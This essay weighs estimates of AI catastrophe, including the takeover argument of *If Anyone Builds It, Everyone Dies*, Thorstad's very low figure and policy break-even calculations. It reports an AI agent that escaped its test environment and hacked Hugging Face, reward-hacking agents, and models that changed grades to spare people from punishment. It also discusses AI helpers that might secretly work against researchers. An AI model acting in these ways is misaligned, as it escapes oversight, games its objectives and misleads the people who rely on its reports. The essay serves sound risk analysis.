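A critic can show that a developer's safety case is incomplete by establishing one serious objection to it. The critic doesn't have to write a full case that the system is dangerous, because the developer wants to expose other people to the risk and has most of the evidence. To reject a claim that the risk is below one in 10,000, a critic only has to show that 1% is plausible. But someone who claims that catastrophe is 90% likely should write a case in the same form as the developer's, because a gap in the developer's case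 can't establish a claim that strong.

| Part | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Top claim | "If a company builds superintelligence with current methods before 2035, the chance that humanity permanently loses control is over 80%" |
| Sub-claims | Current methods can produce superintelligence; it will have goals that conflict with human survival or control; it will overpower human oversight; people won't be able to recover |
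| Evidence | For each sub-claim, results from existing systems and reasons to expect them to hold for far more capable ones |
| Assumptions | Training methods stay broadly the same; no government stops the project |
| Defeaters | Training reliably produces harmless goals; rival AI systems keep one another in check; early accidents lead to effective restrictions |
| Reopening conditions | Dated indicators, with the size of the change each would justify |

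The sub-claims follow Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, who rewrote the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a safety case. They found that the argument fits that form and that evidence exists for each part, though much of the evidence is theory and analogy because the system doesn't exist yet. They suspected that nobody could dismiss every significant defeater. A case with that much doubt left could still justify calling the risk unacceptable, but it could hardly justify putting the probability of catastrophe near 100%.

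Their own treatment shows why such a document also needs hostile reviewers. They accept as a "true enough" simplification that AI systems trained by reward should be modeled as seeking power. Thorstad and Gallow dispute almost exactly that step, so the document should list the dispute as an open defeater.

The step from losing control to the final outcome also needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for an initial failure doesn't establish that the failure will spread, that intervention will fail, or that recovery will be impossible. An author who claims extinction has to explain why nobody survives in remote places, and one who claims permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could never regain control. If the author also wants a treaty banning superintelligence, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would add two sub-claims: that a treaty is the best way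 to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments need to adopt it now. They think the book argues for both far less fully than for the danger.

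## A very high and a very low estimate checked step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is one of the most confident forecasts of AI catastrophe in print. Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's report puts the risk at 0.00002%, which is among the most confident forecasts of safety. People tend to examine only the one they dislike, but the same checks apply to both: what the claim covers, what it assumes, which steps the conclusion depends on most, how sure its author has to be that the argument is sound, and what would count against it.

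### Putting the claims on the same footing

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves out a condition. According to Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), they mean that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly present conditions and with roughly current techniques.

| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Everyone on Earth dies | AI systems that seek power permanently disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe |
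| Condition | Someone builds superintelligence with something like present methods | None |
| Deadline | None | 2070 |
| Probability | Near certainty | 0.00002%, or one in five million |
| Form | A causal argument | Six conditional probabilities, multiplied |

The book's claim is conditional, so it isn't a p(doom). Governments might stop the race, or researchers might switch to very different methods first. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that a company will build superintelligence with present methods, and 99% likely that everyone dies if one does, has a p(doom) of about 59% from this route. Soares seems to think the condition matters a lot. According to a summary of his replies in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

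Thorstad's figure includes the chance that nobody builds the dangerous systems. His first two steps, that people can build these systems and will have strong incentives to do so, have a combined probability of 15%. Dividing his total by 15% gives the chance of catastrophe if both steps are true, which is about 0.00015%, or one in 680,000. This still isn't fully comparable with the book's number, since Carlsmith's definition includes systems that beat the best humans at only some important tasks. But it shows that doubt about whether the technology will exist doesn't explain the gap. If near certainty means 99%, the book's odds are 99 to 1 in favor of catastrophe and Thorstad's are 680,000 to 1 against, so the odds differ by a factor of about 67 million.

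### The premises of the book

Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, defends the book using a list of its premises by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. ("IABIED" is short for the book's title.) Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads. Condensed, the list is:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than people, and eventually will. Chess and Go programs didn't stop improving when they reached human level.
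2. Developers grow AI systems through training and don't design them piece by piece, so they can't specify a system's values or check them.
3. Training a system to be competent gives it goals of its own as a side effect, and these won't match human values.
4. Almost any goal gives a superintelligence reasons to gather resources and to get rid of people who might switch it off.
5. Developers get only one chance, because the first failure with a superintelligence kills everyone.

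The first premise is the condition in the title, so near-certainty about extinction has to come from the other four. If each of those had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 66%. For a result of 95%, the four chances would have to average 98.7%, and for 99%, about 99.7%. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to this framing because they think survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Still, their argument depends on all four premises, so it fails if training usually produces harmless goals or if developers can recover from a dangerous mistake.

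The third and fourth premises depend on claims about training and instrumental convergence that are too weak to support figures like 98.7%. Several of the book's best-informed critics, who accept that superintelligence would be very dangerous, focused instead on the fifth premise.

### Whether developers get only one chance

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sudden jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence. If progress is continuous, she wrote, developers will have more than one try at making AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares give the sudden jump only two sentences in their introduction and don't defend it. Collier considers herself one of the people who worry seriously about superintelligence, so she has no general motive to dismiss the danger.

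Harms answered that the book doesn't need the jump. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote its takeover story so that the AI, Sable, can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. Harms compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid spotted late. Engineers already have spacecraft and know a lot about flying them, but if the mission fails, everyone dies. He thinks today's alignment research is similarly relevant but not enough.

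Rob Bensinger, who also works at MIRI, illustrates the same point in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day may not predict what he does after it.

In the comments under Harms's essay, Collier conceded that she had overstated the book's assumption, but she kept two objections. First, Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their title that everyone *will* die. She would have agreed that the chance of death is unacceptably high, but their claim is much harder to defend. Second, intelligence may not be enough to take over the world. An AI designing a biological weapon might have to run slow experiments, and the biologists she had asked were all very skeptical that it could skip them. Reviewers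 disagree on this second point. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds Yudkowsky and Soares most convincing on whether a superintelligence could kill us, and weaker on the premises they leave unstated.

Harms and Bensinger are right that there is only one first encounter with a system that could win, however slowly AI reaches that point. But that doesn't tell us how likely people are to fail. A crew that had deflected nine smaller asteroids would also get only one chance at a large one, but it would have better odds than a crew that had never flown a mission. To get from "one chance" to "near-certain failure", Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that practice on weaker systems won't help much.

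### Whether the practice will help

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research and used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, explains the gap most clearly in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He says the book slides between two claims. The first, which he has a lot of sympathy for, is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. The second is that everyone will die if anybody builds it at all. The second follows from the first only if the world will still look much like today's when superintelligence arrives, or if the differences won't matter.

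Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second assumption and say almost nothing to defend it. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers will probably have worked for years with AI systems much stronger than those of 2025, and will have seen them misbehave with real consequences. He expects this period to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, describes how such opportunities might build on one another. In passages that Bensinger quotes, MacAskill imagines people aligning systems slightly below human level, then working with those systems to align the next generation, and so on. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and in a podcast he narrowed his own figure to 1–10%.

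Bensinger replies, partly paraphrasing a colleague, that people and weaker AI systems racing toward superintelligence would make "basically none" of the alignment progress they need. If researchers asked an AI system for help, it might be as stumped as they are, secretly work against them, confidently lead them in the wrong direction, or visibly get nowhere. He adds that AI companies don't behave like the careful engineers in MacAskill's picture. The companies rushed to connect their best systems to the internet and have dropped safety commitments when these became inconvenient.

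Bensinger's list leaves out the possibility that AI systems do useful alignment work that people can check. He gives reasons to think this is difficult, but near-certainty about extinction requires it to be almost impossible. If this approach has even a 10% chance of preventing extinction, the probability of extinction given superintelligence can't be above 90%. MacAskill makes essentially the same argument when he asks how anyone can be so confident that today's methods, if they are insufficient, will remain so after years of further work with help from AI systems of roughly human ability.

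MacAskill's lower figures have a weakness too. Suppose the ladder has eight rungs, each with a 95% chance of holding. The chance that they all hold is 66%. Developers could recover from a failure on a low rung, so not every failure would lead to a takeover, but a careless company could easily push the risk above 10%. Bensinger also notes that Paul Christiano, who did the most to popularize the idea of gradual progress, gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics might move him to 50%, and he later lost that bet.

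At one point Bensinger and MacAskill were defending claims that don't conflict. Bensinger listed the things he thought MacAskill's optimism assumed, said it was hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them were true, and concluded that the chance of ruin was at least 10%. MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misread several of his views, and that a 10% chance of ruin was neither the book's thesis nor what he had criticized. Bensinger apologized for any misreading and said that MIRI cares much more about slowing the race than about whether the risk is 20–50% or higher. That priority is reasonable, but this reply doesn't defend the claim in the book's title.

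The speed of AI progress is only part of the dispute. In the book, Sable becomes dangerous during a single sixteen-hour run, and Collier considers this exactly the sort of jump that the authors say they don't need. Bensinger says they took the idea from OpenAI's o3 model, which had recently attempted the ARC-AGI puzzles. He guessed that the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, would be a similar milestone for a later model. A proof made with AI followed in November 2026, about fourteen months after his guess. That supports his judgment of what AI systems would soon be able to do, but it isn't evidence of what they would want.

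The "basically none" claim is one of the few parts of the case that people can test without building a superintelligence. Researchers could hide a harmful goal in a model and ask other AI systems to find and remove it, and a separate team could check the result. If the AI systems did this reliably on models much stronger than themselves, the book's fifth premise would be much weaker. If the AI systems kept failing as the models improved, MacAskill and Shlegeris should raise their estimates.

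### Thorstad's two small numbers

Thorstad's total is tiny because he gave alignment difficulty a 0.1% chance and disempowerment a 0.5% chance. In his review, he asked for a clearer account of what Carlsmith meant by planning and of how much strategic awareness the systems would need. He also wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, which bears mainly on the 0.1% estimate, and doubted that AI systems would disempower humanity permanently, which bears mainly on the 0.5% estimate.

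These are good reasons to give lower figures than Carlsmith's 40% for each step, but not to choose 0.1% over 5%. Being 99.9% sure that alignment won't be hard takes strong evidence that it will be easy, and pointing out that somebody hasn't proved it will be hard doesn't provide that evidence.

He would be unusually optimistic even without numbers that small. If he raised both of them to 10% and kept his other four, his total would be 0.04%, or about one in 2,300. That is still a tenth of the estimate by Ben Garfinkel, the next most optimistic of the reviewers who gave a figure for every step.

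The two numbers also don't fit together well. The 0.5% is supposed to be the chance of disempowerment if alignment has turned out to be hard and power-seeking systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that case, something Thorstad gave a one-in-a-thousand chance has happened, which should make him doubt the outlook behind both estimates.

Suppose he is 99% confident in his outlook and gives 1% to a gloomier one, under which each of the two steps has a 50% chance. If alignment turns out to be hard, Bayes' rule raises the gloomier outlook from 1% to 83%, because that result is 500 times as likely under it as under his own. The chance of disempowerment is then about 42%, and the total comes to 0.011%, or 500 times the figure he gave. The 1% and the 50% are invented, and the calculation ignores what the two outlooks imply about the other steps. But the total would still rise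 a lot for anyone who doesn't give the gloomier outlook almost no chance.

Thorstad's low numbers make his view easy to test in one direction. Multiplying his probabilities for the first four steps gives a one-in-22,000 chance that, by 2070, alignment proves hard and power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers put the same chance at 13.5%. If both things happened by 2070, the evidence would favor Carlsmith by a factor of 3,000, but any other outcome would favor Thorstad by a factor of only 1.16.

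### His later case, and the answers to it

Thorstad has since developed his objection to instrumental convergence at much greater length in a June 2026 paper. He argues that none of the leading arguments shows that AI systems would go as far as disempowering humanity to get power.

Thorstad also asks how badly misaligned a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about people losing power, or want something else so much that it outweighed their interests. The usual examples of training gone wrong are far milder. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that was supposed to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.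 These were simple systems, and he expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material.

In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung defends the steps that Thorstad rates lowest and concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His four premises are that people will be able to build AI powerful enough to do this, that they will have reasons to build it, that aligning it looks like a hard technical problem, and that misaligned systems will try to disempower us because doing so would help with many goals. Thorstad rejects the inference in the last premise, citing Dung's paper. To answer Thorstad, someone would have to add a reason why AI systems would lack the scruples that keep most people from seizing whatever would be useful.

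Bensinger offers such a reason in his reply to MacAskill, who also thinks that today's systems are imperfectly but not catastrophically misaligned. As an AI system becomes more capable, it finds options that its developers never imagined and never trained it to refuse. A system that behaves well when the worst it can do is cheat on a test may not behave well when it could take over a country. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges future systems by how current ones behave. But it shows only that good behavior might not last, which is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

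An incident in July 2026 also weakened part of Thorstad's case. The OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face was complex and broadly trained. The incident is a better example of misdirected pursuit of a goal than the bucket or the keys, and it suggests that broad training doesn't remove such behavior. It still falls far short of showing that a system would disempower humanity to achieve its goal.

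It isn't clear whether Thorstad still holds the figure of 0.00002%, so it is best cited as what he wrote in his review of Carlsmith's draft. His 2026 paper mainly argues that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail, and a reader could accept all of it and put the risk at 1% or at 0.00002%. The paper also restates Carlsmith's six steps as separate claims, without making each conditional on the ones before, so their probabilities couldn't simply be multiplied. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argued against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. That might lower the 75% he once gave to the feasibility step, but halving that number would only halve a total that other people think is too low by a factor of thousands.

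### How sure each side has to be

We can solve the soundness formula for *q*, the chance that an argument is sound, to find how confident someone must be in the argument before they can hold a given estimate.

For the low claim, make the generous assumption that the risk is zero if the argument is sound. All of the remaining risk then comes from the chance that it isn't. If the risk would be 1% in that case, holding an overall estimate of 0.00002% requires:

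(1 − q) × 1% ≤ 0.00002%, so q ≥ 99.998%

The argument can have at most a one-in-50,000 chance of being unsound.

For the high claim, suppose that the argument gives doom a 99% probability if it is sound, that the risk would be 10% if it failed, and that someone wants to hold 95% overall:

99% × q + 10% × (1 − q) = 95%, so q = 85/89, or about 95.5%

Here the argument can have at most about a one-in-22 chance of being unsound. The 99%, 10% and 95% are illustrative and don't come from Yudkowsky or Soares. The 1% in the low case is also an assumption, but the 0.00002% is Thorstad's. The table shows results for different values of the risk that would remain if each argument failed.

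| Risk if the argument fails | Confidence needed to hold 0.00002% | Confidence needed to hold 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 98% | 96.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.98% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 99.998% | 95.9% |
| 10% | 99.9998% | 95.5% |
| 50% | 99.99996% | 91.8% |

The high claim requires roughly the same confidence in every row, but the confidence required for the low claim depends heavily on what a person would believe without the argument. Someone who already put the risk at one in 100,000 on other grounds could reach 0.00002% with 98% confidence in the argument, but they would then have to defend the one in 100,000 estimate.

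How sure someone must be that their argument is sound also depends on the size of their estimate. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 99.9%, and the risk is 10% if the argument fails. Someone who estimates 99% on that basis has to be 99% sure that the argument is sound. Someone who estimates 60%, using an argument that gives 99% and a risk of 10% if it fails, as in the first example, has to be only 56% sure. On the low side, someone who estimates 0.1% and would otherwise say 1% has to be 90% sure of their argument.

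Thorstad needs his argument to be far more reliable than the book's defenders need theirs to be, because his number is more extreme, not because it is low. A forecaster who gave doom a 99.99998% probability would face the same problem. The comparison also doesn't show that 95% is justified. It takes a lot of confidence to be 95.5% sure of an argument that has four disputed premises, when several well-informed people who share most of its concerns have rejected its conclusion.

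Someone could reach 99.998% confidence more easily with two separate arguments, each of which would establish safety if sound. If the arguments failed independently, they would need only about 99.6% confidence in each. Thorstad has something like this, since he doubts both that alignment is hard and that disempowerment would follow. But his reasons overlap, so both arguments could fail together if AI systems turned out to seek power much more than he expects.

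### Which criticisms survive

Collier's objection that the book needs a sudden leap in AI ability fails as she first put it, which she partly acknowledged. Yudkowsky's bad record of predictions doesn't refute the argument either. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. His record is a reason to give his confidence less weight and to examine the premises.

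The complaint that AI systems don't want anything has also grown weaker. Gowers relied mainly on it in an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025. It was also the central objection in Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, whose author has since added a note about evidence from Anthropic that points the other way. Models graded transcripts after learning that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", and they gave good grades about 74% of the time. When they learned that a good grade would lead to punishment, they gave one only 3% of the time. A system that changes its verdict to spare somebody is acting as if it wants something. But wanting to spare people is a humane preference, so the result is also some evidence against the premise that training produces goals unlike ours.

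Collier's charge that the reasons have changed while the conclusion stayed fixed still partly holds. She says Yudkowsky predicted alien values in 2006, when he expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand, and predicts alien values now because nobody writes the goals by hand. Harms replies that the worry was always that nobody knew how to give an AI the right values by any method. If so, the present methods are much less central to the argument than the second premise suggests.

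No reply has disposed of the objection that the book shows what *might* happen but claims that it *will*, and some of the book's admirers share it. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies". Alexander also recommends the book but, according to Collier, is much less certain of its main premise. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise considers the thesis unproven. Gowers, who read the book in the autumn of 2026, found it better than the reviews had led him to expect and repeats many of its arguments, but he is still far too uncertain to recommend any position on the risk. He and most of these reviewers came away with a view closer to the weaker claim that Shlegeris says he would fully support, which is that nobody knows whether humanity will survive and that AI developers aren't on track to show that their systems are safe.

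Thorstad's 0.00002% estimate is open to the criticism that he gives reasons to doubt the case for catastrophe but then uses probabilities that would need proof of safety. His later papers strengthen the doubts without supplying the proof. He could easily fix this by assigning 10% to each of the two disputed steps, which would make his total 0.04%. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 1% could hold that figure with about 95.6% confidence in the argument, almost exactly the confidence that the example of 95% doom requires. Two other criticisms fail. Critics can't dismiss his estimate merely because it sounds absurd, since multiplying several ordinary doubts can give a very small number. Nor can they refute it by repeating that power is useful for most goals, because he distinguishes what is useful from what an agent would actually do.

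## Whether a disputed probability should guide policy

Even after the most extreme estimates are thrown out, a careful person could defend a 0.5% or a 50% probability of AI catastrophe, and officials who have to pass a law or divide a budget can't wait for the disagreement to be settled. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think officials should ignore all of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction by AI well enough for a government to impose burdens on people because of it.

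### The case for ignoring the number

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on legitimacy. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that it shouldn't rely on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would hurt the people and companies that benefit from them. A forecaster whose probability leads to such a restriction owes people an explanation, unlike someone who predicts the winner of a horse race.

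They consider three kinds of explanation that might persuade a skeptic. One is past frequency. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and the result might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it picks. But extinction by AI has no comparable reference class.

A probability can also be based on a model. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though none ever has, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often larger ones occur and how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. With AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has reliable equations for either.

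The remaining basis for a probability is judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the participants' written explanations contained the same kind of speculation anyone might offer. A good track record doesn't help much, because scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with the Brier score, it would take about a trillion questions to show that a perfect forecaster beats one who never goes below 1%. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than a person could answer.

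They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible."

In November 2026 they returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organizations to change more slowly, which would delay its effects. They treat alignment as only one defense among many and want resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) to become central.

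They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume, and plan to test regularly whether it can. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is a better response to weak evidence than the 2024 essay gave, because it identifies evidence worth collecting. But resilience costs money too, and a government deciding how much to spend on it still has to judge how likely the harms are.

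### What follows from distrusting the number

A decision can depend on a probability even if nobody states it. If a government takes the 2024 advice literally and adopts only policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, it will do exactly what it would have done if it were certain that the risk was zero. In a comment under the essay, a reader similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restricting AI development would probably increase it, as they also claim. The reader added that policies should have to make sense if the risk is high, too.

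Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this question by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable, but it is a view about fairness, not about AI. It is also less convincing when the people who stay free may be endangering everyone else, since the people at risk could ask for a justification too.

Forecasters who disagreed with the essay pointed out that "negligible" is also an estimate, and a vague one. Numerical estimates make changes of opinion easier to see. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022. By February 11 they had raised it to 70%, and the invasion began 13 days later. Forecasters of a war have fresh news every day, so this example doesn't show that anyone can forecast extinction.

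Numbers also expose contradictions that might otherwise go unnoticed. Someone might put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, but also think that a huge AI-driven cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. Those figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

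Scott Alexander criticizes a cruder mistake, treating uncertainty about AI as a reason not to worry, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 reply to a post by Tyler Cowen on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but concluding that there was nothing to worry about would be strange. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, including killing everyone, wouldn't make the chance of that outcome 1%, because the possibilities needn't be equally likely.

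Alexander adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. His rule makes the same mistake as the counting argument about AI systems' goals, because it treats the possibilities as equally likely. Uncertainty alone supports neither a low estimate nor a high one. Cowen makes a better point when he says that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, which could lead people to overestimate the probability of destruction.

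Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy, because they never claim that uncertainty makes AI safe. They come closer in a footnote, where they decline to discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Their reason is that only high estimates lead people to demand restrictions.

Much of their argument holds despite these replies. Officials do owe the public reasons, and "the median expert said 3%" is a poor one if nobody can explain the 3%. They are right that AI has nothing like the asteroid model. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, explains why this matters even for a perfect reasoner. People with very different theories of AI can all account for what has happened so far, and the same news can move them in opposite directions. For instance, if a new AI model finds thousands of software flaws, one person may worry more because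 it could be used as a weapon, while another may worry less because it could help fix the flaws.

A commenter objected that aliens on a planet no meteor had ever struck could still work out what a moon-sized one would do. The post's author replied that the aliens would agree about the physics, whereas people disagree about which mechanisms matter for AI. The distinction is fair, but indicators with dates attached can provide some evidence even without an agreed theory.

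Even if nobody can justify a precise probability, it doesn't follow that governments shouldn't adopt costly measures. To decide on a measure, officials often need to know only whether the probability is above or below a certain threshold.

### Finding the threshold

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, which would be a loss of 10,000 units. If the probability of the catastrophe without the measure is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × 0.1 × 10,000, or 1,000p. It is worth its cost if 1,000p is greater than 1, which means that p has to be above 0.1%. In general:

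break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)

Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% expects the measure to save 5 units, and someone who puts it at 50% expects it to save 500. Both should support the measure, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Only people whose estimates are below 0.1% have reason to oppose it. The table shows how this threshold changes with the cost of the measure.

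| Cost | Break-even probability | View at 0.05% | View at 0.5% | View at 5% | View at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | For | For | For | For |
| 1 | 0.1% | Against | For | For | For |
| 10 | 1% | Against | Against | For | For |
| 100 | 10% | Against | Against | Against | For |
| 1,000 | 100% | Against | Against | Against | Against |

Arguing about the probability is a waste of time for the cheapest and most expensive measures, but it matters a great deal for those that cost 10 or 100. Outside audits are probably near the top of the table and a long halt to AI development much further down, but somebody has to estimate their actual costs to be sure.

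A government doesn't have to decide which forecaster is right, either. Suppose it thinks the true risk is either 0.05% or 5%. The measure that costs 1 is worthwhile if the average of the two, weighted by the government's confidence in each, is above 0.1%. The average passes that threshold if the government gives the higher figure slightly more than a 1% chance of being correct. Officials could therefore think the pessimists are almost certainly wrong and still have good reason to adopt the measure. For the measure that costs 10, they would need to give the higher figure about a 19% chance.

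The other inputs are just as open to dispute. If the measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. Two people who seem to disagree about p(doom) may actually disagree about whether the measure would work.

The probability also has to be the risk *without* the measure, and many published figures aren't. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If people were sure to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be foolish. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low figure for AI only because she expects governments to adopt strict rules, and her figure is then no reason to skip them.

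### What the calculation leaves out

A measure can create new dangers. If the one that costs 1 also has a 0.05% chance of causing a separate disaster of the same size, perhaps by concentrating power in a few companies, that adds 5 units to its expected cost. The break-even probability rises to 0.6%, so the person who says 0.5% should now oppose the measure. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development increases the overall risk of catastrophe, no probability of doom would justify the restrictions. Both they and anyone who claims the opposite would have to support their claim with evidence about the restrictions.

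Measures can also have ordinary benefits. Better defenses against cyberattacks would be useful even if AI never threatened humanity. If a measure costs 1 unit and brings 0.9 units of such benefits, preventing a catastrophe has to justify only the remaining 0.1, and the break-even probability falls to 0.01%. This is a strong argument for the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues favor, though not against measures whose main benefit is preventing a catastrophe.

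The size of the loss can also be a problem, because some people count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss enormous. If it is 100 million units instead of 10,000, even Thorstad's 0.00002% would justify the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God. They are right to be suspicious, because a loss that large also gives great weight to any tiny chance that the measure will backfire. The calculation is most useful when its result doesn't depend on so large a loss.

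The test also adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A ban on open models might pass even if most of its costs fell on people who never accepted that the danger was real. Compensation, an expiry date or a legislative vote could make the ban more legitimate, but a more accurate probability wouldn't. Finally, officials can repeal many measures if new evidence is reassuring, but nobody can reverse extinction. This is a reason to act somewhat earlier than the calculation alone would justify, as long as the measure is easy to repeal.

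### How much risk faster growth might justify

Slowing AI down could also mean giving up great wealth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for much faster economic growth. In their main example, AI takes over the important decisions and either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year.

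The answer depends heavily on *relative risk aversion*, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but if it is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being past a fixed limit.

| Relative risk aversion | Largest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
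| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The closest estimates to these come from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave 1% and AI experts gave 6%, assuming AGI by 2070. Both groups should reject the gamble if risk aversion is 1.5 and accept it if risk aversion is 1, so their disagreement about AI matters less here than disagreement about the value of getting richer.

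Growiec and Prettner prefer risk aversion values above 1, which fit most studies of individual people, and conclude that the planner would accept very little risk. However, that result depends on how well off they assume people already are. The figures in their table imply that consumption starts at about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, and growth could add almost nothing. If consumption starts at 100 times subsistence instead, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6% rather than 0.28%, which is about the same as the AI experts' estimate. The case for refusing the gamble is therefore weaker than the lower figure suggests.

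### What a point, a range, a condition and a story hide

A single figure is easy to compare with a break-even probability, but it hides how the forecaster arrived at it. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities the public sees, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser put your chance of going bankrupt at 0.05% and later admitted to guessing, you would feel misled. An AI researcher can explain that no good model exists before giving a number, but other people will quote the number without the explanation. Saying "a small but serious chance" avoids that problem, but it gives officials no number to compare with the break-even probability.

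A range represents disagreement better than a single number, but it doesn't show which values are most likely. Suppose experts tell a minister that the risk is between 0.1% and 10%, and a proposed measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. The measure is justified if the minister uses the ordinary average of the two ends, about 5%, but not if the minister uses their geometric mean, 1%. The minister needs to know how much confidence the experts have in each part of the range.

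In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it separately. Whatever remains is ignorance. For example, if you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and the other 3/6 is ignorance. The true chance could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6.

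In the same way, an expert who says 25% might mean 25% for catastrophe and 75% against, with no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn converts both reports to 25% by comparing only the evidence for and against. Asking his two questions would reveal the difference, so officials would know how much further research might change the answer, but not what to do in the meantime. If they split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the second expert's 25% becomes about 50%. Lohn also acknowledges that combining several experts' answers can give strange results, and that analysts have had less practice with this method than with probabilities.

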